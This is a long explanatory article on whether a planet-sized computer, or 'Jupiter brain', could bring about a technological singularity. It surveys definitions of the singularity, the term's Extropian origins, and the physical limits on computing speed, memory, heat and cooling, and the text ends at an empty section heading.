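# Could a planet-sized computer bring about a singularity? Computing power and the growth of intelligence

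## What is a Jupiter brain, and what would count as a singularity?

A Jupiter brain is a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, changes so fast that people living before it could not foresee life after it. Since the 1990s, some writers have supposed that our descendants, or their machines, could turn the matter of a planet such as Jupiter into computing hardware, and that computing on this scale would amount to a singularity or set one off.

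Whether they are right depends partly on physics and partly on what intelligence gains from more computing. It also depends on definitions, because people use "singularity" for at least three things and "Jupiter brain" for machines that may have no connection to Jupiter.

### Counting computation

"Compute" can mean either computing power or computing work. Computing power is a rate, which engineers usually measure in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) that a machine does each second. Computing work is the total number of operations, measured in FLOP. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day, and a machine a thousand times slower would take a little under three years to do the same work.

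The number 10¹⁵ is a one followed by fifteen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10¹⁸ is three orders of magnitude larger than 10¹⁵. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) puts the human brain at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a range he takes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Such estimates come from counting neurons and synapses, or from scaling up simulations of small pieces of brain, and the uncertainty is wider than this range. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) reported that some participants at a 1992 workshop put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the brain, while others suspected a gap of as many as ten orders of magnitude.

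Today's AI systems use compute in two ways. In training, developers adjust a model's many internal numbers until it performs well on a very large body of data. This large job is done once, and its compute is measured in total FLOP. Running the trained model takes far less compute per answer, but each copy needs that compute again for every answer. The owner of a planet-sized computer could train one model far larger than any in existence, or run an enormous number of copies of an existing model. It isn't obvious that the two would have the same effect on intelligence.

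### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially, in the mathematical sense, if it doubles repeatedly at equal intervals. However long this continues, the quantity remains finite. Under hyperbolic growth, the intervals between doublings shrink fast enough that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

In 1996, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, gave an argument for how computing could switch from the first kind of growth to the second. Hutter quotes it, as does the philosopher David Chalmers in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of design work, and that AI systems as capable as human engineers take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run on computers twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the following two take six months, then three months,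 and so on. These times, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, add up to four years. If speed starts at 1, it is 4/(4 − t) after t years, whereas ordinary exponential growth with a two-year doubling gives 2^(t/2).

| Years after the start | Exponential growth | Hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 40 |
| 3.99 | 4.0 | 400 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite |
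| 40 | about 1 million | no value |

The exponential curve takes forty years to reach a millionfold gain, while the hyperbolic curve reaches it about two minutes before the end of the fourth year.

This result depends on the assumption that each doubling takes the same two years of designers' work. If each doubling required twice as much work as the one before, the designers' greater speed would only offset the extra work, so every doubling would take two calendar years and growth would be exponential.

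### Strict and loose singularities

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because it approaches infinity, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. Hutter similarly defines a singularity as an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time. The fourth year in the table is an example of a singularity in this strict sense.

Most people who have applied the word to technology meant something looser. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress so rapid that history seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thinks von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, not superhuman machines.

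The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with his essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. In a passage that Vinge and Chalmers both reproduce, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Runaway improvement would follow, which Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

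Vinge used the word "singularity" in this sense in 1983 and popularized it with a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He described it as the point at which "our models must be discarded", and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based that forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he would not have counted powerful hardware alone as a singularity, because he regarded superhuman intelligence as the essence of the event. He also described an alternative future in which engineers build very powerful machines but cannot automate the work of designing better ones, and nothing ever "wakes up". He expected people to look back on that as both a golden age and the end of progress.

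Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass audience. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he describes a future period, which he dates to 2045, when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He concedes that the growth rates "will still be finite", though so extreme that they would seem to tear the fabric of history. They must be finite because his case rests on exponential trends, and an exponential curve has no singularity. It also lacks the "knee" at which Kurzweil says growth turns explosive, since the position of the apparent bend depends on how the graph's axes are scaled.

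Chalmers sorts these uses of "singularity" into three senses. In the loose sense, it means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the very strict sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity. He takes the core meaning to lie between these two, as an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a *speed explosion*, a rapid rise in computing speed of the kind Yudkowsky described, and says either could in principle happen without the other. They could also happen together. If every generation of machines took two years of its own working time to build a successor twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years.

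Chalmers does not think that intelligence could literally grow to infinity. Relativity and quantum mechanics would prevent it, and even without them, a finite supply of energy would too. But he finds it unlikely that human thinking is anywhere near the physical limit, so intelligence could still grow far beyond ours. One proposal for reaching that level is a computer made from a planet.

### From the Extropians' list to the Matrioshka brain

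The idea of a Jupiter brain comes from the internet mailing list of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists. The Observer (1995) described a group of them crowded into an apartment in Culver City, California. Their interests included making backup copies of oneself, sending molecule-sized robots through the arteries, founding a floating country and freezing one's brain after death.

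By 1999 the list's members were unsure who had coined the term "Jupiter brain". When one of them asked in the thread *Meme trace* (1999), Anders Sandberg traced the idea to Keith Henson, who had talked of turning Jupiter's mass into computers that would run copies of himself. Sandberg guessed that the novelist Olaf Stapledon was the first to imagine a planet-sized mind. Robert Bradbury, replying in *Meme trace* (1999), objected that Henson claimed no ownership of the idea. Bradbury thought that the term might well be Perry Metzger's, from when the list was private, and that only someone with the old files could settle the question. Four months later, Sandberg (1999) wrote in a footnote to *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* that the term "likely originated" with Metzger. Metzger is still usually credited, on the basis of recollection.

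Sandberg's paper surveys how physics limits the density, speed, size, cooling and internal communication of very large computers. It defines a Jupiter brain as a computing system "on the planetary scale or beyond". In the comments under his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg later remarked that the name is a little misleading, because the machine might be nowhere near Jupiter's size and might look nothing like a brain. People usually picture it running minds that exist as software, either one gigantic intellect across billions of processors or a whole society in virtual worlds.

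People used the term "Jupiter brain" loosely, and often jokingly, from early on. In *Jupiter brain substrate*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building one from magnetic monopoles, which nobody has ever observed, and calculated that Jupiter's entire mass would then fit into an object about a metre wide.

In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), a message to the list that July, Bradbury argued that the Jupiter brain was obsolete because a solid body of that size could not use a star's full output without melting. He proposed surrounding the star with nested shells of computing hardware, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Having noticed how much a good name had done for black holes, he called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian dolls. The shells need not be solid. As Bradbury explained in *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains* (2004), he was building on a 1960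 proposal by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had in mind a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits around a star, now generally called a Dyson swarm.

### The claim

In the July message, Bradbury claimed that his Matrioshka brain would have between 1,000 trillion and 10,000 trillion times the thought capacity of the entire human population. Even a machine a billion times weaker would have a million times humanity's capacity. If we use Hutter's figures for the brain and the 1999 population of six billion, the claimed capacity is very roughly 10⁴⁰ to 10⁴² FLOP/s.

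That number describes a machine that uses a whole star's light and much of a solar system's matter, so it can't simply be applied to a planet. It comes from an email, and Bradbury wrote in *Matrioshka Brain detail* (1999) that even his longer paper, *Matrioshka Brains* (1999), was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation. The larger problem is the word "thought". In the July message, Bradbury describes computing as "intelligence" in a parenthesis, but he doesn't argue that a quadrillion times the operations would produce a quadrillion times the thinking, or any new kind of thinking.

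Hutter is more cautious and says that the laws of physics will probably prevent a singularity in the strict sense. But present computers are so far from the physical limits, he says, that converting Earth into *computronium* (matter arranged as the best computer physics allows) would produce a vastly different world, which people consider "a reasonable approximation to a true singularity". Jupiter has about 318 times Earth's mass, so if the approximation holds for Earth, it should also hold for Jupiter, provided that somebody can convert it. Hutter allows that engineering difficulties might halt the process long before it reaches computronium. In that case the outcome could be closer to what the economist Robin Hanson expects, which is another jump in the growth rate like those that came with farming and industry, with an economy that doubles every month or even every week.

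Hutter makes the approximation claim in a single sentence of his paper and does not say how different a world must be to qualify. He separately discusses at length whether anyone would experience so much extra speed as extra intelligence.

Writers also disagree somewhat about whether the computer or the singularity comes first. Bradbury offered the Matrioshka brain as an architecture for "the post-singularity age". In Kurzweil's six epochs, the Singularity begins in the fifth, and intelligence saturates the matter of the universe only in the sixth. For both of them, a singularity makes computing on an astronomical scale possible. A planet-sized computer can bring about a singularity only if the hardware could come first, or if its arrival is itself the singularity.

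Hutter distinguishes two routes to a singularity. In an *inward explosion*, a fixed amount of matter is turned into better and better computers until it has become computronium. In an *outward explosion*, computers of constant efficiency take in more and more matter until they have used up everything within reach, which could be the Earth, the galaxy or more. People watching an inward explosion from outside would eventually see only a strange physical process they could no longer follow. An outward explosion would threaten them, because they would have to compete with it for resources and would probably lose. Computing today grows in both ways, through more chips and better ones. A Jupiter brain would require a very large outward expansion, from today's chips to a planet's worth of matter, and its computing power would depend on how far the inward improvement had gone.

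No such machine could produce a strict singularity, because a finite planet computing at a finite rate never reaches infinity. A singularity in the loose sense, or in Chalmers's core sense, may still be possible, but only if physics, energy and engineering allow computing power on that scale, and only if that power would change intelligence in kind. The change would have to produce something like the superintelligence that Chalmers describes, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

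## How much computing does physics allow a planet?

Jupiter's computing power has no single physical limit. The maximum is about 10⁷⁸, 10³⁸ or 10³⁰ operations a second, depending on which rule we apply and how much energy we assume. The large numbers come from theorems about different things: how fast matter can change its state, how many states fit into a region of space, and how much heat a machine gives off when it discards information.

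### Energy and speed

A computer works by passing from one state to another, and the states have to differ enough for something to tell them apart. In quantum mechanics two states are *orthogonal* if some measurement can distinguish them with certainty. The physicists Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time

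t ≥ h/4E = πħ/2E

to move from any state to an orthogonal one. Here h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and ħ is h/2π. It follows that the system can make at most 2E/πħ such changes a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for every joule.

The proof is short. Any quantum state is a combination of components with definite energies Eₙ, each with some probability pₙ. Each component has a phase, like the hand of a clock, which turns at a speed proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at time t and the state at the start is S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ), and the two are orthogonal when S = 0. For every x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Setting x = Eₙt/ħ and averaging over the components gives

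Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S.

When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are zero too, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t must be at least h/4E.

The total computing speed is the same however the designer divides the energy. If N logic gates share it equally, each runs at 1/N of the speed that a single gate would reach with all of it.

The full rate of 2E/πħ applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. For a long sequence of different states, which is closer to what a computation needs, Margolus and Levitin found a maximum of half that, about 3 × 10³³ changes a second per joule. This factor of two matters far less than the definition of E, which includes only energy above the lowest state that the system can reach. A stone has enormous energy in its mass, but this doesn't let it change faster unless some process can release that energy.

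The mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann had arrived at a similar limit in the 1960s by combining E = mc² with the uncertainty principle. His limit is c²/h, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second per kilogram, a quarter of what the later formula gives for the same energy. He multiplied it by the mass and age of the Earth to get 10⁹³ bits, and called any problem that needs more than this "transcomputational". One example is testing every combination of inputs to a circuit with 309 inputs. Critics objected that Bremermann had misread the uncertainty principle. The physicist Rolf Landauer, whom Sandberg quotes, complained that anyone can write E = h/t on a napkin and pass it off over lunch as a fundamental limit: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Bremermann's number turned out to be roughly right despite his faulty argument.

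Even the later theorem limits how often a system can reach an orthogonal state, rather than limiting computing directly. Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, constructed a counterexample to most writers' assumption that each step of a computation needs at least one such change. In this design, a register records which step of the program the quantum computer has reached. Jordan spreads the register over a huge number of steps, as a broad wave that travels along the program. Because the wave is about as wide as the program is long, it still overlaps heavily with its earlier position after many steps. The machine therefore passes through essentially three orthogonal states, however many gates the program has. Idle steps at the start and end of the program ensure that the wave begins before the first real gate and usually finishes after the last.

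In this construction, the number of gates per second per unit of energy grows in proportion to the length of the program, without limit. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a limit requires further assumptions, such as a maximum density of information and a maximum signal speed. A review, *Quantum speed limits* (2017), repeats the point. Limits on information density and signal speed are both reasonable assumptions for a planet. Jordan's machine, as he describes it, also needs a separate quantum bit for every step of its program, and those bits take up space. So 2E/πħ is still a sensible benchmark for a machine of fixed size, though it isn't a proven limit.

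Some very small devices reach the limit. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers do so if we count only the energy of the interactions that operate their gates, while conventional electronics fall far short because every gate moves millions of electrons. A warm, disordered machine can't reach the limit exactly. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) proves that no "faithful" state can, meaning a state with some probability spread over every possibility open to the system. Ordinary thermal states are faithful.

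### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

The MIT engineer and physicist Seth Lloyd made the best-known use of the bound in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000). He imagined a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, about the size of a laptop, that uses all of its energy for computing. By E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the Margolus-Levitin formula allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

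Lloyd calculates the maximum memory from the number of distinguishable states a system can have. A system with 2ᵐ states can store m bits, so its memory is greatest when its entropy, the logarithm of the number of states, is greatest. For a fixed energy and volume, this happens when the energy takes the form of radiation and low-mass particles at a single temperature. For a kilogram in a litre, that temperature is about 590 million kelvin and the memory is about 2 × 10³¹ bits, each of which can flip about 10¹⁹ times a second.

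To use the energy locked in its mass, the computer has to stop being ordinary matter and become a ball of plasma. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion and says that "packaging issues alone" make the limit unlikely to be reached. His calculation also assumes complete control over the state of every particle, which nobody knows how to achieve at such temperatures. Laboratory quantum computers run at low energies and temperatures so that their operators can control them.

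Even a machine with near-perfect control would make some errors, which it would have to get rid of as heat through its surface. Lloyd calculates that it would overheat if more than about one operation in 10¹⁰ went wrong. Even at that error rate, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, the power output of the Sun, would have to flow through a box the size of a laptop. Lloyd takes this as a clear sign that a real machine would have to run more slowly.

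He also considers squeezing the kilogram into a black hole. The maximum rate stays the same, but the memory falls to 4 × 10¹⁶ bits, and the hole evaporates in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, after some 10³² operations. We can't tell whether it would do any useful computing in that time without a theory of quantum gravity, which doesn't yet exist.

The paper's estimate for ordinary matter is less famous but more relevant to planets. If each of the roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores one bit, electrical forces between nuclei and electrons can drive about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, or 10⁴⁰ operations a second in total. Sandberg derives the same speed for molecular computers from the strength of chemical bonds. Above about 10¹⁵ changes a second, each change involves more energy than the bonds can withstand, and the machine starts to break up.

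This "ordinary" computer is ten billion times slower than the plasma, yet by Hutter's upper estimate one kilogram of it would match 10²⁴ human brains. Like the plasma, it isn't a design for a machine. Lloyd points out that reading out even 10²³ bits one at a time, at a trillion bits a second, would take thousands of years, and his figure doesn't yet account for heat.

### How many bits fit inside a planet

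Lloyd's memory estimate depends on which kinds of particle exist. The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, does not. It says that a region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most

I ≤ 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits.

The argument for it comes from black holes. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the area of its horizon, and the total entropy of the universe, black holes included, should never fall. Bekenstein (2003) explains in *Black holes and information theory* that if a small capsule of mass m and radius b is lowered as gently as possible into a large black hole, the horizon's area must grow by at least 8πGmb/c², whatever the hole's charge or spin. The capsule's entropy disappears from view, so the growth of the horizon has to make up for it. The capsule therefore can't have held more entropy than that growth represents. Converting the area into bits gives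 the formula above.

For Jupiter, with a mass of 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg and a radius of 70,000 km, the bound is about 3 × 10⁷⁸ bits. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, a reply to supposed counterexamples, Bekenstein stresses that the bound applies only to a complete system whose own gravity is weak. Jupiter easily qualifies, since it would have to shrink to a radius of about three metres to become a black hole.

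The bound is so loose that it is hardly a constraint. By Sandberg's calculation, it would allow a single hydrogen atom to hold about four million bits. Even Lloyd's plasma, an extreme case, holds about 11 orders of magnitude fewer bits than the bound permits for its size. If Jupiter stored one bit in every atom, it would hold about 10⁵⁴ bits, 24 orders of magnitude below the bound for a planet of its mass and size.

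There is also some doubt about what kind of information the bound limits. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, tested it on a quantum communication channel, where "information" has a precise meaning. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits, but it held for a weaker quantum resource called the zero-bit only if the sender as well as the receiver worked under a restriction. This exception would not help someone store data in a planet, which would run out of atoms long before the Bekenstein bound mattered.

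### What it costs to forget

The limits so far concern the energy a computer contains. That energy need not turn into heat, just as a pendulum need not use up its energy on each swing. Landauer's limit concerns the energy a computer gives off as heat.

Suppose that a machine erases a bit, by setting it to 0 whatever it was before. Two possible pasts now lead to the same present. But the basic laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one, so the difference between the pasts must still exist somewhere. If it isn't in another part of the memory, it has gone into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. The least heat this can produce, at a temperature T, is

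kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and at 3 kelvin, the approximate temperature of empty space, to a hundredth of that.

In the 1950s von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must dissipate at least this much energy. Landauer showed in 1961 that only operations that lose information must do so. Turning 0 into 1 and 1 into 0 can in principle dissipate no energy, because the output determines the input. The operation AND, which returns 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, loses information when it returns 0, because the inputs could have been any of three pairs.

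Physicists in France and Germany tested the limit in 2012 with a bit made from a tiny glass bead. A laser held the bead in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the traps and pushed the bead so that it ended up on the same side wherever it had started. They used the bead's recorded path to calculate the heat released. As they slowed the erasure, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there. Later experiments with tiny magnets were consistent with the same limit.

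The limit assumes that a machine reuses its memory. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows how easily ignoring this assumption can hide the energy needed to acquire information. A machine with a supply of blank memory, all zeros, can copy data into it reversibly and produce as little heat as you like, but this uses up blank memory that somebody had to prepare. A planet's supply is finite. If Jupiter had one blank bit per atom, and each atom carried out 10¹⁵ operations a second with one leftover bit from each, the blanks would run out in a millionth of a billionth of a second. After that the machine would have to erase the leftover bits or find a way to undo them.

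### Reversible computing

Reversible computing uses only operations that can run backwards. In place of AND, for instance, it can use the Toffoli gate, which has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits pass through unchanged, and the third flips only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and the original inputs are still there.

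This leaves a trail of intermediate results. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed how to clear it without erasing anything. The machine runs the program forwards, saving every intermediate result, and copies the answer into blank memory. It then runs the program backwards to undo the intermediate results, leaving only the input and the answer. Any computation can be done this way, so computation itself has no minimum heat output.

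Reversible computing takes extra time and memory. Running the program backward to clear its record of intermediate results roughly doubles the number of steps, and the record takes up memory. Bennett later found ways to clear the record in stages. According to Sandberg, a program that takes T steps and S bits of memory can run reversibly in time proportional to T, with memory proportional to S × Tᵃ, where a can be any positive number, however small. If a is 0.1, a program of 10²⁰ steps needs about a hundred times its normal memory, leaving aside constant factors that grow as a shrinks. Real circuits must also switch slowly to approach zero heat, which makes the computation slower still.

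Error correction produces heat even in a reversible computer, because turning many possible wrong states into one right state erases information. Each corrected bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so the total depends on how often errors happen. A designer can make thermal errors rare by storing each bit behind a high energy barrier. The chance that random heat will push a bit over a barrier of height B is proportional to e^(−B/kT). A high barrier doesn't have to waste energy, since reversible operations can recover the energy they put in. For a typical chemical bond, with B about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, this factor is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ at room temperature and 7 × 10⁻²⁶ at 125 kelvin, which is a strong argument for a cold machine. But cosmic rays and faulty parts also cause errors, and cooling doesn't eliminate those.

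Observing the outside world also forces a computer to erase data, which produces heat. A computer can undo its own steps because it has a record of them, but it can't do the same with observations of a universe that changes unpredictably. Once its memory is full, it has to erase old data to make room for new. Sandberg notes that a planet-sized civilization might choose to ignore the outside world. That would avoid that heat, but it isn't obvious what use such a computer would be to anyone outside.

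A cold machine would have to erase bits sparingly. Sandberg's Zeus design, for example, is a diamond-like sphere of 1.8 Earth masses at 4 kelvin. It can radiate only 10¹⁰ watts, about the output of ten large power stations, which limits it to 2.6 × 10³² erasures a second. Sandberg estimates that it could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations a second, based on 5 × 10³⁷ processing nodes. But his dimensions leave room for only about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes, which would perform 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second if each took one picosecond per operation. Even at that lower rate, Zeus could erase only one bit for every 200 million operations.

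Today's hardware is nowhere near this. Engineers have built reversible electronic circuits since the 1990s, and Lloyd reports that they gave off considerably less heat than conventional ones. In 2025 a start-up, Vaire Computing, was working with a prototype silicon chip designed to recover part of the energy used by an arithmetic circuit. That would be valuable in a data centre, but a machine like Zeus would have to recover almost all of the energy.

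### Three figures for Jupiter

We can now work out the three numbers at the start of this section.

Jupiter's mass of 1.9 × 10²⁷ kg is equivalent to 1.7 × 10⁴⁴ joules of energy. The Margolus-Levitin formula gives a limit of 6 × 10³³ operations a second per joule, or 1.0 × 10⁷⁸ operations a second for the whole planet.

Jupiter radiates about 8 × 10¹⁷ watts at a temperature of about 125 kelvin. Roughly half of this power comes from absorbed sunlight, and the rest is heat from the planet's interior. Erasing a bit at 125 kelvin takes at least 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the same power could erase at most about 7 × 10³⁸ bits a second.

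A recent AI chip does about 10¹² FLOP per joule. For 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 is rated at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 700 watts, or 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Its successor, the B200, is rated at a little over 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 1,000 watts, or about 2.2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Shorter numbers make chips several times more efficient, but memory, networks and cooling use some of the power in a real data centre. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, 8 × 10¹⁷ watts would support 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s, or about 10³⁰.

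| Energy | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All of Jupiter's mass, 1.7 × 10⁴⁴ J | Margolus-Levitin bound | 10⁷⁸ operations a second |
| Jupiter's radiated heat, 8 × 10¹⁷ W at 125 K | Landauer limit | 7 × 10³⁸ bit erasures a second |
| The same power | A recent AI chip, 10¹² FLOP per joule | 10³⁰ FLOP/s |

The first two results differ by a factor of about 1.5 × 10³⁹, for two reasons. One is that the first result uses all of the planet's mass-energy at once, while the second uses only the energy the planet gives off. At its present rate, Jupiter would take 2 × 10²⁶ seconds to radiate away all its mass-energy, or about 500 million times the age of the universe. This difference in energy accounts for 26 of the 39 orders of magnitude.

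The other 13 orders of magnitude come from reusing energy. Under the Margolus-Levitin bound, a gate keeps its energy and can reuse it for the next operation, whereas under Landauer's limit the energy used to erase a bit is lost as heat. At 125 kelvin, the energy needed to erase one bit could drive about 7 × 10¹² operations every second if a gate kept it.

The two figures don't contradict each other, because a reversible machine could do far more operations than erasures. To run at 10⁷⁸ operations a second and give off no more heat than Jupiter does now, it could erase only one bit in every 10³⁹ operations. Even if Jupiter ran at Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter, about 2 × 10⁶⁷ operations a second, it could erase only one bit in every 3 × 10²⁸ operations.

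The first figure is useful to a forecaster only for showing that the amount of possible computing is finite. It assumes that the whole planet has been turned into usable energy, which would destroy the planet. Nuclear fusion would release less than one per cent of the mass-energy, and nobody knows a practical way to release the rest.

The second figure is a useful ceiling, but it counts erased bits, and a FLOP can involve many erasures. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes something like a thousand elementary logic operations. If each operation erased one bit, 7 × 10³⁸ erasures a second would amount to about 7 × 10³⁵ FLOP/s. That is roughly a million times what today's chips could do with the same power, and it is the most that conventional, irreversible chips could achieve at this temperature. Any higher forecast relies on reversible computing or more power. *A Mathematical Framework for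 AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) similarly bases its physical ceilings for self-improving AI on the energy needed to erase bits and a facility's power supply, both of which an operator can measure.

The third figure is the best starting point because it assumes only existing technology. By Hutter's range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a brain, it equals the computing power of 80 trillion to 800 trillion human brains, or 10,000 to 100,000 times the present human population. Present chips also leave room for improvement. A brain runs on about 20 watts, as Takahashi and Hayashi note, so on the same range it does 50 to 500 times as many operations per joule as our chip.

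By 2025, the largest training runs with estimates published by outsiders had used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A machine running at 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP/s would do that much work in less than a thousandth of a second. Developers seldom disclose how much compute they use, and later runs may well be larger, but a run a hundred times larger would still take less than a tenth of a second.

These estimates assume that the computer has enough power. Heat that leaves Jupiter at 125 kelvin can't run a computer at that same temperature, because heat can do work only when it flows to something colder. A body of Jupiter's size and temperature can shed 8 × 10¹⁷ watts of heat, and a machine running at that limit would need a separate supply of useful energy to match. That is more than 200,000 times the electricity the world now generates, and it would power some 800 trillion chips.

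## Could a computer that large be cooled, and would it work as one machine?

Spread evenly through Jupiter, 8 × 10¹⁷ watts is about half a millionth of a watt per cubic metre. At that density, a single 1,000-watt AI chip would need nearly two cubic kilometres. The power density is so low because a large body has little surface area for its volume. Doubling a sphere's radius multiplies its volume by eight but multiplies the surface area that can release heat by only four.

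### The largest sphere that can cool itself

In *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg turns this into a formula. Suppose that each cubic metre of a spherical computer produces P watts of heat. A sphere of radius R then produces (4/3)πR³P watts. If it cools only by glowing, each square metre of a perfectly radiating surface at temperature T gives off σT⁴ watts, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, so the whole surface gives off 4πR²σT⁴. The two totals are equal when

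R = 3σT⁴/P.

Any larger sphere would get hotter than T. Sandberg sets T at 3,600 K, the temperature above which he expects any molecular material to melt. The last two rows below apply his formula to two real planets.

| Heat per cubic metre | What produces that much | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million W | A chip giving off 100 W per cubic centimetre | 29 cm |
| 62,000 W | Quantum-dot logic, a proposed circuit that stores bits in trapped electrons | 470 m |
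| 14,300 W | A human brain | 2 km |
| 4.5 W | | 6,400 km (Earth) |
| 0.4 W | | 70,000 km (Jupiter) |

These radii are overestimates. The formula assumes that heat flows freely from the centre to the surface, and no known electronics would work at 3,600 K. The radius depends on the fourth power of the temperature, so a more realistic temperature makes it much smaller. At 600 K, where Sandberg thinks that gears a few nanometres wide might begin to fail, a machine with the brain's power density could have a radius of only 1.5 metres.

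A cold machine can radiate even less heat. The minimum heat released by erasing a bit falls in proportion to temperature, T, but the heat that the surface can radiate falls as T⁴, so the maximum number of bits a sphere can erase each second is proportional to T³. Warming Jupiter from 125 K to 300 K would allow about 14 times as many erasures per second but would require 33 times the power.

Errors complicate the choice of temperature. Sandberg considers a nearly reversible computer whose only heat comes from correcting errors. When it is very cold, most errors come from cosmic rays and faulty parts, and warming it allows a larger machine because the surface can radiate more heat. Heat causes most of the errors when the computer is very hot, so the machine can be largest at a temperature in between. His formula puts this temperature at about 480 K for bits held by ordinary chemical bonds,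 with one non-thermal error per million bits each second.

### Slower parts, more computing

A designer can also reduce the heat by running the machine slowly. In nearly reversible circuits, an operation that takes twice as long produces about half the heat. The circuit also performs half as many operations per second, so its heat output per second falls to about a quarter. *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) derives this trade-off from general physics, showing that the heat from an operation multiplied by the time it takes can't fall below a constant that depends on the machine's energy.

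Sandberg applies it to the quantum dots in the table. Slowing them to about 3 per cent of full speed cuts their heat by a factor of a thousand, and the largest radius grows from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. The larger sphere has a billion times the volume, so even at 3 per cent of the speed it does about 30 million times as much computing as the smaller one.

It also uses a billion times as much material, so each kilogram does less computing. In the first part of *Engines of Parsimony*, the Cambridge mathematician Hannah Earley (2020) worked out how total computing grows with size when the designer always picks the best speed. Her result applies to any computer that receives its power and loses its heat through its surface.

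A conventional computer produces at least a fixed amount of heat per operation, and that heat must escape through its surface, so its total speed can grow only as R², where R is its radius. Only as much of its volume as an outer shell would hold can compute, and the rest must sit idle or store data. A reversible computer can use its whole volume if each part runs slowly enough. The best speed for each part falls as 1/√R while the volume grows as R³, so the total speed grows as R^(5/2).

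Increasing a computer's radius from one kilometre to Jupiter's 70,000 kilometres would multiply its volume by 340 trillion. By Earley's rules, the same increase would multiply a conventional computer's speed by about 5 billion and a reversible computer's by about 1.3 trillion.

A computer with no friction would do better still, since its speed could grow with its volume. The computer scientists Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli described one that computes with perfectly elastic billiard balls, which bounce off each other and off carefully placed walls. Bennett calculated that the varying gravity from turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomize the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. Earley uses the example to explain why a working computer always needs some power to keep it on course.

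### Pipes and radiators

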